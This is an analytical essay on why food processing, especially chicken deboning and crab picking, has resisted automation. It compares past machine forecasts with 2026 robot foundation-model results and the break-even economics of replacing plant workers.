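Some machines do deliver an intact, valuable piece. Since about the 1950s, the American company Gregor Jonsson has sold shrimp peelers that handle each shrimp separately and can leave the tail on. Global Seafood Alliance's *New equipment offers alternative to manual processing*, a 2005 article by a Gregor Jonsson vice president, puts their speed at 4,000 to 6,000 shrimp an hour, compared with 360 to 720 for a skilled person. Workers still have to place every shrimp in a tray by hand, which lets the machine make the same cut each time with small adjustments for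 size.

Fish filleting is a more important exception because it is so common. Baader developed filleting machines between the world wars, and in 1954 the British factory trawler *Fairtry* took some to sea. The fish travels along a guide that keeps it centred on its backbone. Pairs of round knives cut along both sides of the backbone and then free the flesh from the ribs. The fillet comes off in one piece, though the machine can leave some flesh on the bones, and people often have to trim the fillets and remove small bones. The machine works without the cameras and learned control that Sashimi-Bot needs to slice a loin already off the bone.

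A fish suits this method because its skeleton is nearly flat and symmetrical, so the backbone can guide the knives. In a blue crab, the lump meat sits in a walled cavity, which a machine has to open before lifting out the soft meat without tearing it. The need for an intact product therefore suggests that a task will be hard to automate, but does not rule it out. Fixed machines can produce an intact product if a few simple cuts will free it and the animal has first been positioned correctly, often by a person.

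Changing the product might also reduce the premium for whole pieces. Maryland Sea Grant's *Seafood Technology* describes a way to bind small pieces of crab into something that looks and tastes like jumbo lump. If diners paid lump prices for it, a machine that broke up the meat would destroy less of its value, and crab plants would have much less need for a robot that can scoop.

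## What can robots do with their hands in 2026?

Engineers design every part of a shrimp peeler, filleting machine or lamb saw around one job. Since 2023, the leading robotics companies have instead been training one large model on many tasks, often with several kinds of robot, then adapting it to a new job with a few hours of examples. If this works, it could bring automation to trades like crab picking that are too small to pay for decades of special engineering.

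### How a robot foundation model works

Google's RT-2, introduced in July 2023, set the pattern for later robot models. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains that Google took a model already trained on images and language from the internet and trained it to produce movements instead of words. Given a picture from the robot's camera and a question about what to do next, the model produced numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the process repeated. A simple task could take dozens of these cycles.

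The model learned how to move a robot from more than 130,000 examples, which workers recorded over 17 months by steering 13 robots by remote control. Most of the tasks were picking things up and opening drawers. The model also drew on what it had learned from the internet, so the robot could move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift even though she appeared in none of the robot recordings.

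Delicate work needs faster corrections. Several of Google's roboticists left to help found a company called Physical Intelligence, whose first model, π0, sends out motor commands up to 50 times a second. Physical Intelligence used a technique called flow matching, in which the model starts with a short sequence of random motor commands and improves it in steps:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *δv*(*A*ₙ, *o*)

Here *A* is the whole sequence of commands, and *o* is the robot's current observations and its instruction. The network predicts *v*, the change that would bring the sequence closer to the movements in its training data, and *δ* is the size of the step. After a few steps the robot carries out the commands and starts again with new images.

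The last stage is fine-tuning. A person steers the robot through the new job, often hundreds of times, and the model learns to imitate the recordings. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) shows roughly what this achieves. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 everyday challenges for robots, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. The company fine-tuned its model on many of them, with under nine hours of recordings for most tasks. The robot succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average. A model that had learned from images and text but not from robots failed at every task, even after fine-tuning.

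Earlier food robots, such as the beef-scribing robots and the Maryland crab cutter, detect particular features of the animal and use rules written by engineers to turn those features into a cut. A foundation model turns images directly into movements, so switching to a new product means recording new demonstrations instead of rewriting the software. But its failures are harder to diagnose. An engineer can check whether a scribing robot found the right rib, while a foundation model may produce its movements without ever locating a rib.

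### Epoch AI's survey

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI published on 10 February, Rivière and Denain (2026) tried to establish what robots can do reliably, since company videos show them at their best. The survey covers 14 tasks, 11 of which mainly involve handling objects. Rivière and Denain chose tasks that matter economically, use skills with other applications, and had enough evidence to judge. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is the ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. They excluded robots that follow a script or need a person to steer them, which rules out most industrial robots.

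They then placed each task on a five-level scale.

| Level | Meaning | Handling tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash |
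| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | None |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility |

All three of the survey's navigation tasks had reached one of the top two levels. Rivière and Denain argue that this is because navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

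The one handling task that robots do in production is also fairly forgiving. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, picks goods out of storage compartments and puts others in, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of Skittles. It works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and possibly 99.9 percent.

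A 99% success rate would not be enough for every food job. On a cone line running at 35 birds a minute, a robot with that rate would fail about every three minutes. It also couldn't undo a bad shoulder cut, whereas a warehouse robot that drops a book can often pick it up again.

Most robots in the survey were three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But in 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does less than seven hours' worth of human work, and one working at a tenth does two. A plant could run several slow robots side by side only if they were cheap and it had the floor space.

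### Laundry and cooking

Folding laundry is probably the household task most like handling meat, because cloth also changes shape when a robot touches it. Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success in folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Its robots took about five times as long as a person on simple items and at least ten times as long on jeans.

DYNA Robotics had the best evidence from long runs. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4 percent. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60 percent of a person's. That seems generous, because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person takes about a minute, and few people would need that long. The company's commercial work is more persuasive. In three months, the company folded over 200,000 towels for ten paying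 clients, and 99 percent met the quality standard.

Towels are soft, but one towel is much like the next, and a robot can shake out a bad fold and start over. Pieces of raw meat vary more, and a robot cannot undo a cut.

Cooking had the widest gap between what robots had demonstrated and the full task. Robots had made an omelette, cooked shrimp in a pan and put together a peanut butter sandwich, but apart from specialised appliances, none had made pasta or a salad. None had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations either. Rivière and Denain think timing makes cooking especially hard, because overcooking can't be undone.

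Few robots in the survey could transfer a skill to new tasks or settings, which the paper calls the main bottleneck. Most had practised one task in one setting. Laundry and tidying were exceptions, and Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen. But in the company's demonstrations with a key, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks rather than how locks work.

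### Results since February

Parts of the survey were soon out of date. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes two trials that Physical Intelligence reported two weeks after the survey. At a cleaner's, a laundry robot ran by itself 92 percent of the time. In a warehouse, another robot packed 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds. Both figures come from the company, but the trials took place at working businesses.

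A robot that needs help 8 percent of the time needs nearly five minutes of help an hour. One person could in theory look after about a dozen such robots if no two ever needed help at the same time.

In April, a rival company, Generalist AI, introduced a model called GEN-1. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), the company reported 99 percent success on certain tasks, up from about 64 percent for its previous system, and speeds up to three times higher. The model needed roughly one hour of robot data to learn a new task. However, the company could choose which tasks to report.

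The more important change is that skills learned on one robot can sometimes transfer to another. Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms although nobody had demonstrated folding on them. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that the model had learned to fold on much smaller, hobby-grade arms and had used the industrial ones only for other tasks. If this works more widely, a food company could record demonstrations on cheap arms in a laboratory and use the recordings to train the expensive, washable arms in its plant.

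Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August, tested whether a robot could pick up a new task from a single demonstration, without further training. The robot averaged a 59 percent success rate across ten tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar. Brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task raised that to 83 percent. The company describes the tasks as simple and short, and the success rates as modest.

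Robots can now transfer some short skills to new tasks and new arms. In February, the survey found little evidence that they could. Their success rates after transfer are still far below the 99 percent that warehouse robots achieve on familiar work.

The wording of an instruction can also change how often a robot succeeds. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can …* reports that a robot using Physical Intelligence's new model succeeded in 5 percent of early attempts with an air fryer. After a researcher spent about half an hour improving the instructions, the success rate rose to 95 percent, so the robot evidently already had the necessary skills. It still could not make toast from a single command, though it could if someone talked it through the steps.

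Swings that large make it hard to compare success rates from different laboratories. Stanford's AI Index found that robots failed about 88 percent of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Physical Intelligence's robots failed about half the time on Holson's challenges, but they had practised each one. Independent testing would help, but it is expensive because someone has to own the robots and reset the scene after every attempt, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* One shared scheme, RoboArena, relies on volunteers to compare pairs of control programs, and some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

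### Robots that handle food

Food companies have begun to try these models. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest ones to outside developers, who upload recordings from their own robots and get back a fine-tuned model. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists Chef Robotics, whose robots portion ingredients into ready meals, among the companies with early access. CloudChef, which makes robots for commercial kitchens, and an unnamed dairy company worked with Physical Intelligence more directly.

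Portioning is a sensible first food task for robots. The robot scoops an ingredient such as rice or diced chicken from a tub and drops it into a tray. It doesn't matter which pieces it picks up as long as the portion weighs the right amount, which a scale can check immediately. If the portion is too small, the robot can add more.

Even so, loose food causes trouble. The failures mentioned in the announcement include an ingredient that would not stay in the scoop. Developers dealt with such problems by recording demonstrations, training and testing the model, and using the failures to decide what to record next. Using this method, another customer, Almond, took four days to teach a robot to smooth the rough edges of metal spacers.

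The announcement gives no figures for the food robots' success rates, speeds or food waste. It mentions that some users had network problems, since most ran the model on remote computers. A short delay is harmless when a robot is filling a tray that can wait, but it could ruin a cut.

Restaurant robots also leave the difficult cutting to people. Chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, have used a pair of robot arms called Zippy to cook meat on a hot plate. According to Rivière and Denain, Zippy works at about 60 percent of human speed and adapts to the ingredient in the pan, but people peel and cut everything first.

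For raw food, the best results from learned control still come from small programs that researchers trained for one job, such as peeling cucumbers or cutting a chicken's shoulder joint. Physical Intelligence did get its robot to peel an orange, but the gripper could not do it unaided, so the team broke the rules of the challenge by giving the robot a tool. The robot had to track which parts it had peeled and press hard enough to lift the skin without damaging the fruit. This is a step towards food processing, but processors would also need to know how much of the fruit remained after peeling.

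### Do robots need better brains or better bodies?

Roboticists disagree about why robots are still unreliable. One side blames poor control, which it attributes to a shortage of data. Physical Intelligence argues that Moravec's paradox exists largely because people don't write down how they do physical tasks. Nobody posts instructions for moving your arm while you scrub a pan, because people already know how and can't put it into words.

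Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, cites a finding by Epoch AI that supports this view. The largest manipulation models are trained with only about 1 percent as much computing as leading AI models in other fields, so developers could afford far more computing if they had enough data to justify it. *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* describes companies trying to collect more data by filming people as they cook at home and sew in an Indian textile workshop.

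Rodney Brooks thinks most of this training footage lacks essential information because it shows how hands move but doesn't record force or touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers first worked out which information to feed it. Speech systems, for example, use methods from the telephone industry, which had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound people need to understand it. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

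His second objection is that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks has a commercial interest in this debate, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked why it doesn't build humanoids. But Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, which does build humanoids, makes a similar point. He says many current designs sacrifice "reliability and manufacturability" (Dave Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*).

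The gap between human and robot hands is large. According to Inference Magazine, a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one commercial robot hand advertises 17 sensors and another has 94. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, but the Shadow hand, which its makers call the most advanced of its kind, can carry only 4 kg.

Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had shared many of these doubts. He designed his challenges partly to require force and touch sensing, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, using cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson explains that a wrist camera can reveal force indirectly. As the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening. Holson now thinks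 useful home robots are at least six years away, whereas he previously estimated at least 15 years.

Cameras can't substitute for touch when a knife is deep inside a chicken's shoulder, because the blade is hidden. In Yang and colleagues' clay-model trials, force readings more than doubled the share of clean cuts. Because their sensor measured only the force on the knife, boning a chicken may not require anything like human skin. Other researchers are adding touch directly. *李飞飞教机器人摸麻将挤牙膏，AI终于有“手感”了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr, describes T-Rex, a June project that used rapid touch feedback to help a robot hold an egg, squeeze toothpaste and screw in a light bulb.

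Remote control offers a simple way to tell whether a robot's hardware or software is at fault. If a person can steer the robot through a task to record a demonstration, its body is good enough for that task, and any later failure on its own comes from the control program or its data. By this test, better software could do a lot with existing machines, since people recorded demonstrations of nearly all the tasks that the robots later completed only half the time. But hardware still rules out some tasks, and Physical Intelligence never attempted to hang up an inside-out shirt because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit in the sleeve.

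This test doesn't measure wear. A hand can survive a few hundred demonstrations and still break after a month of shifts. For food plants, that risk is mainly an argument against humanlike hands. A plant can instead bolt a knife or a scoop to the arm. These tools are less versatile, but staff can wash and replace them.

### Can a language model do the job instead?

Language models contain a great deal of information about physical work, but it took them a long time to apply any of it. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) describes a test in which leading models had only to write a plan for machining a small brass part, a routine job for a machinist. Most could not even describe the part correctly from pictures. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got most of the part's features right in about one attempt in four, but its plans were still unworkable.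 They called for clamping the part over the spot that needed drilling, and they did not account for a long, thin piece of brass bending under the cutting tool.

Karvonen, who had made rocket engine parts for a living, blamed the shortage of written knowledge. Machinists learn what they need to know from mentors and expensive mistakes. He predicted a period when AI automates much office work but leaves skilled physical jobs largely unaffected.

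Those models are now several generations old. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a different and in some ways harder test in which language models had to control robots. The models were given a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When they chose each movement themselves, the best model finished 5.5 percent of the tasks and several finished none. But newer models got further before they failed, and were better at reaching and grasping the right object.

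The language models did much better when they supervised a robot foundation model, which handled the movements. But on most tasks, the foundation model did even better without a supervisor. The strongest language models were a net help only on tasks the foundation model could not do alone.

By mid-2026, language models' general reasoning ability had not given them the skill to steer robots the way people do by remote control. These results bear on the suggestion that a sufficiently capable AI could simply do so. Speed was also a problem for legged robots. Keeping one balanced takes about 83 commands a second, and the language models managed fewer than one, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while waiting for each answer. An arm bolted to a table can wait more easily, so in a food plant slow answers would matter less than clumsy control.

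### Humanoid production and prices

Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster than their skill. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. The 432% increase implies about 4,700 a year earlier.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. The head of another Chinese industry body put the number above 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026). The highest figure is about twice the lowest, possibly because the counts define a humanoid differently, but all of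 them indicate rapid growth.

Prices vary even more. Rivière and Denain list the Unitree G1 at $13,500, 1X's Neo at $20,000 and Figure's humanoid at $130,000. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reported in June that prices for commercial and industrial models were falling steeply as production rose. The cheaper robots already cost less than an American meat worker's annual wages, so price would not be much of an obstacle if they could do the job.

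Few humanoid robots do manual jobs yet. The Straits Times' *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (2026) describes hundreds of humanoids boxing, making lattes and doing laundry for the crowds at a Shanghai conference in July. The best factory example in Epoch AI's survey is the Chinese battery maker CATL, which says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. Hyundai and BMW are testing humanoids. Xinrui Bi of AgiBot, one of the two largest humanoid makers, said that robots could not yet run fully on their own at scale "because there is not enough data".

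There are still few robots to run the software, however good it becomes. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that even if robots' abilities improved overnight, factories would need time to build more of them. The highest estimate for the first half of 2026 is about 40,000 humanoids, roughly a sixth of the workforce in US poultry plants alone.

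## Is food processing a fair test of physical automation?

Food plants may have automated slowly because engineers could not build machines that worked well, or because labour was so cheap that better machines were not worth buying. If cheap labour caused the delay, rising wages could end it within a few years, and pay for manual work might well rise if AI took over much of the rest of the economy. If instead the machines cut badly, higher wages would speed up automation only by making plants more willing to accept poor cuts.

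### The break-even calculation

A plant that replaces people with a machine saves their wages, but it loses any extra meat the machine leaves on the bone and has to pay for the machine. It breaks even when

*n* = (*yv* + *c*) / *w*

where *n* is the number of workers replaced, *w* is what each one costs the plant in a year, *y* is the extra yield lost in percentage points, *v* is the annual value of one point, and *c* is the annual cost of owning the machine.

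For chicken, Ai-Ping Hu and Jeyam Subbiah estimated in comments to ASME that a point of yield is worth $1.5 million a year (*v*) and that the machine loses three to four points (*y*), so the lost meat costs a plant $4.5 million to $6 million a year. Median pay for cutters and trimmers was $38,300 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Meat, Poultry, and Fish Processing Workers*. At that wage, the machine must replace 117 to 157 people just to offset the lost meat. Each $500,000 a year in ownership costs adds another 13.

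Workers cost more than their wages. If benefits, payroll taxes and training bring the cost to $45,000 each, the range falls to 100 to 133 people. Hu says in *Robotics and automation in meat and poultry plants* (Mitchell, 2016) that deboners need several weeks of training and that plants often lose the equivalent of their entire deboning staff in a year.

The weakest part of the calculation is "yield", which the sources measure differently. Subbiah's percentages describe meat left on the carcass, while Hu values one percent of yield at $1.5 million without specifying what it is one percent of. If Hu means one percent of the meat a plant sells, then a machine that recovers 83 or 84 percent where people recover 87 loses 3.4 to 4.6 percent of sales, and the break-even point rises to between 135 and 180 workers. If Hu means one percent of the breast meat, multiplying Hu's figure by Subbiah's percentages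 is a mistake. According to Robinson, Gary McMurray, who led Georgia Tech's work on the deboning robot, valued a one percent loss of breast meat at $2.5 million per plant. USDA's *Center for Scalable and Intelligent Automation in Poultry Processing* measures lost yield as a share of "total yield weight".

Hu gave the same $1.5 million figure in 2016 and in the ASME article, which ATRP's *2023 Spring PoultryTech* (2023) reprinted. Meat prices changed between 2016 and 2023, so the figure is best treated as a round number.

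Sources disagree about whether machines lose meat. In Mitchell's article, Hu says that fixed automation raised yields by at least 2 to 3 percent over workers, who tire and leave more meat behind as the shift goes on. If so, a machine would be worth at least $3 million a year before any savings on labor, and American plants would have had little reason to keep their cone lines. But most plants kept them, and the companies selling the machines admitted that a good crew recovered more meat. Wayne Daley, another Georgia Tech engineer, says in ASME's *Engineers Cook Up New Robots for Hungry Food Industry* that the industry is unhappy with the yield of every automated device for deboning breasts. Hu's 2016 claim is probably wrong, or true only of tired crews.

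### Could a plant save that many workers?

Meyn's fastest breast machine can debone about 56,000 birds in an eight-hour shift and save the labor of about 31 people, going by the company's claimed speed and the number of people who work alongside the machine. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the plant, and the available figures for plant size differ widely. Hu told ASME that one percent of yield is "a couple of nickel's worth of meat per carcass". At ten cents a bird, $1.5 million a year corresponds to 15 million birds, or about 58,000 per working day. Yang and colleagues describe plants that process 300,000 birds a day.

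| | Plant with 58,000 birds a day | Plant with 300,000 birds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour machine shifts needed per day | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Workers replaced | About 32 | About 166 |
| Wages saved per year | $1.2 million | $6.4 million |
| Meat lost per year, if one point costs $1.5 million | $4.5–6 million | $4.5–6 million |

The smaller plant would lose a lot of money. The larger one would gain $0.4 million to $1.9 million, before paying for the machines, and only if they performed as well as Meyn claims. Baader's breast machine would do worse because it needs more workers around it. With margins this narrow, differences in wages and bird size could easily determine whether a plant gains or loses money. This is consistent with European plants adopting breast machines while some American plants removed them.

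Rising wages have already reduced the number of workers a machine must replace to break even. Cutters and trimmers earned a median of $22,720 in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. At that wage, and with the same value for a point of yield, a machine had to replace 198 to 264 people. Pay has since risen by 69 percent, so an equally capable machine now needs to replace about two-fifths fewer. If pay doubled from its current level, the number would fall to between 59 and 78.

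Improving the cut would also help a lot, because one extra point of yield is worth the wages of 39 people, which is more than the Meyn machine saves in a shift.

### Other costs, and the supply of workers

In 2016 an automated cutting or deboning system could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. Nathan Wrench of Cambridge Consultants, a product design firm, told Mitchell that switching would be a "no brainer" once a robot cost only three times as much as a worker did in a year. That was about $66,000 at the time and would be about $115,000 now. By 2020 the Georgia Tech robot cost $25,000, though presumably without installation. It still wasn't on sale, so the purchase price can't have been the obstacle.

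It may matter more for larger projects. Tyson planned to spend about $250,000 on deboning equipment for each job the equipment would eliminate. At current wages, recovering that money would take six and a half years, even if the machines wasted no extra meat.

Barbar and colleagues point out that a machine is a less attractive investment if the plant must expand its building or stop production to install it. A fixed machine can also halt the whole line when it breaks, so Georgia Tech considered a module that staff could wheel away for repair. According to a PricewaterhouseCoopers report cited by Mitchell, adoption was slow mainly because robot parts did not meet sanitation rules for surfaces that touch food. The problem extends beyond the United States. CORDIS's *Towards sustainability in meat production*, an EU project summary, describes advanced robots as out of reach for many meat companies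 because they are expensive and inflexible.

Profit margins are thin, and processors seem to delay investment in good times as well as bad. In 2012, the consultant Jerry Dyer told the Provisioner that innovation had stalled because ingredients were expensive and there was too much chicken on the market. At the end of that year, McMurray said in Meat+Poultry's *At the speed of automation* that processors put off automation when times were good.

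Plants can also usually find people who will work for low wages. The median cutter makes about 25 percent less than the median US worker. Ireland's meat industry relies heavily on workers from outside the European Economic Area, for whom the government issues hundreds of permits a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Danish robots lighten the meat work load*. Barbar and colleagues note that Australia and Europe, where labour costs more, have automated further.

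But low wages don't help a plant that can't hire enough workers. Dyer thought the case for advanced cutting machines rested on the shortage of qualified people willing to do the job, not on wages. Barbar and colleagues cite plants that ran six days a week to produce five days' output because they were short of staff. The break-even calculation leaves out these shortages. A machine that fills a vacant position prevents lost production, which may be worth much more than one worker's wage.

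So money explains part of the delay, but some plants still decide that robots aren't worth the money. Grylls (2026) reports in *The competition has the same machines. Now what?* that the meat company Dunbia removed robots from its Cross Hands factory, and presents the site as proof that another robot is not always the smartest investment.

For chicken breasts, though, the machines were not worth buying mainly because they did not cut well enough. Processors bought the lamb saws, and Kilcoy bought its scribing robots, because those machines worked well. Yang and colleagues blame the lack of reliable, fast deboning on gaps in the research, such as control methods that ignore how several soft materials bend and tear together. Some of the trouble starts before deboning. Dyer estimated that about 20 percent of wishbones were already broken on arrival in the deboning room, and that removing one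 takes "a big chunk of expensive meat".

### How past forecasts turned out

McMurray's team had worked on the problem for eight years when its prototype was ready to test in June 2012, according to Newser's *Holy Grail of Robots* (2012). "We did not understand the science of cutting," McMurray said. The table compares forecasts from June 2012 onward with what happened.

| Forecast | Made | Result |
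|---|---|---|
| The robot will match or exceed the efficiency of manual deboning (McMurray) | May 2012 | Still a research goal in 2026 |
| Robots are "edging closer to reality" on processing lines (Meat+Poultry) | End of 2012 | Too vague to score |
| Machines will do new poultry jobs "within another year or so" (Daley) | Undated, before any plant trial | First plant trial of the deboning robot described in 2020 |
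| The deboning robot will be operating in plants within a year (Hu) | February 2016 | Trial at 15 birds a minute described in 2020; no commercial version found |
| The price of automated cutting systems will eventually halve (Hu) | February 2016 | Robot cost fell from over $200,000 to $25,000 by 2020 |
| Machines will match human yield at line speed in five to ten years (Doug Britton, Georgia Tech) | 2017 | Open until 2027, but looks unlikely |
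| Beef scribing will be automated in one to four years (Khodabandehloo) | 2019 | Roughly on time |

The forecasts about prices and about scribing, a fairly simple cut, did well. The forecasts that failed were about a difficult cut in a working plant. ATRP (2026), the annual report of Georgia Tech's poultry research programme, still lists a shoulder-cutting system "that rivals human performance" among its research projects.

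The misses are weaker evidence than they look. Five of the seven forecasts came from one research group, and most of those concerned one robot, so the misses are close to a single repeated mistake. Researchers also have reasons to sound hopeful about their own projects. Five to ten years seems to be an especially popular forecast. Simon Langhorn of Marel gave that range in 2018 for American plants to catch up with European ones, and Ekrem Misimi, who led the Sashimi-Bot project, has given it for robotic deboning.

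Part of the mistake was probably to see 95 percent accuracy as nearly finished. Hu told Mitchell that the robot had reached 95 percent and needed 99.99, and expected a lot of work on closing that gap during 2016. The team had to make failures 500 times rarer, going from two bad cuts a minute to about one every four hours on a line running at 40 birds a minute.

The National Provisioner made a similar mistake around 2014, when it described the robot as reacting to its surroundings like a human, "only it can do it better and faster". At the time the robot had worked only on birds on stationary cones.

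### Why forecasts about AI erred the other way

Most people who made forecasts about AI in the past two years underestimated its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

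Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were fairly close. The median missed badly only on Cybench, where it was 62 percent and the result was 82.

The chicken record and the AI record can both be accurate because they measure different things. A benchmark measures how many problems a system can solve, and 94 percent is an excellent score, but a plant would soon scrap a deboning machine that spoiled 6 percent of its birds. An AI system can also discard its failed attempts at a mathematics problem, whereas each failed cut wastes some chicken.

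The insiders were also late by very different amounts. Todd found that things AI company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, at most three times as long. Hu's one-year estimate has stretched to more than ten years.

Todd's evidence on the wider economy is consistent with the food record. Although people underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

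However, Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that forecasts based on old robots could be too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his estimates fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. If learned control has started a faster trend in robotics, projecting the pace of deboning research from 2012 to 2020 into the 2030s could lead to the same mistake. The Bureau of Labor Statistics may be doing something like this when it projects that employment of meat cutters and trimmers will grow by 6 percent between 2025 and 2035 and describes their work as "not easily automated".

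### Reasons the record may mislead

Deboning, crab picking and muscle pulling get attention because they are still difficult to automate and people still do them. Anyone who studies only such jobs will conclude that automation has failed. Evisceration gets less attention now that machines do most of the work. Even within deboning, automation worked much better for legs than for breasts. Meat+Poultry described a Japanese machine, the Toridas Mark 2, that used X-rays to debone up to 1,000 chicken legs an hour in 2012. Its maker said that this was four times as fast as deboning by hand, with a comparable yield.

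Research budgets were also tiny. The federal grant for poultry robots is $5 million over four years. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in that much about every 26 minutes at their July 2026 annualised revenue of $100 billion, a figure reported by Todd. The meat industry has spent far more than the universities, and Thomas says it is investing billions of dollars in automating difficult jobs. But much of that money buys equipment that already works, and very little pays for the kind of long, speculative research that produced modern AI.

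Most attempts also came before learned control, and older robots had slow sensors. Failures caused by those limits are weak evidence of what a modern robot could do. Subbiah said in 2023 that automated machines cut for a bird of average size and shape, "but no chicken is that size or shape" (Georgia Tech's announcement of the grant). McMurray told Meat+Poultry that the first tenth of a second of a cut was critical and might provide six force readings, while the software needed 80 or 90 to tell meat from tendon or bone.

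If variability was the main obstacle, learned control targets the right problem, and the early results are encouraging. Yang and colleagues' learned program avoided bone in half of its cuts on real chickens. Reaching Hu's 99.99 percent would require halving the failure rate about 12 times, though the two measures may not be identical. That would take until about 2037 at one halving a year from 2025, or until about 2031 at two a year.

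Faster improvement is possible. Generalist AI's success rate on some tasks rose from 64 to 99 percent between one system and the next, which means the failure rate halved about five times. But the company chose the tasks, and later halvings may be harder because they involve rare events, such as a wishbone that is already broken. Learned control also doesn't make a robot washable or let it see through flesh.

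### Reasons to take it seriously

Lack of demand can't explain the slow progress, since plants have wanted a deboning machine for decades. Funding was small but steady. The state of Georgia was paying for the robot by 2012, and work that began around 2004 continues 22 years later. Researchers had time to abandon bad ideas and try others.

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their development had much more funding than food-processing automation. They still needed more than fifteen years of testing on public roads, and early predictions about them were wrong, so a large budget doesn't remove the delay between an impressive demonstration and routine use. In both fields, demonstrations showed that a machine could do the job under favorable conditions, and developers spent the following years working on rare failures. Because self-driving cars did eventually come into use, the comparison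 supports expecting a long delay but not the idea that machines will never do the work.

Much of the early work on self-driving also predates today's large models, so we can't tell from the comparison whether learned control will shorten the delay next time.

### How much weight should a forecaster give it?

The test is fairest for jobs that closely resemble deboning, where mistakes can't be undone, the feature that guides the cut is hidden, and a damaged product loses much of its value. For these jobs, food processing's record deserves more weight than any laboratory success rate. The lamb saw took about five years to go from first prototype to regular use, and the chicken-shoulder robot is still not in regular use after 14. A forecaster might reasonably start from that range for a comparable machine with a working prototype today, then shorten it somewhat for better software and larger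 budgets.

Evidence from food processing perhaps deserves about a quarter of the weight in judging robotic manipulation in general, with the rest going to robots' recent performance on ordinary tasks. Many physical jobs allow a second try. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, and towels, unlike much food, aren't priced by weight.

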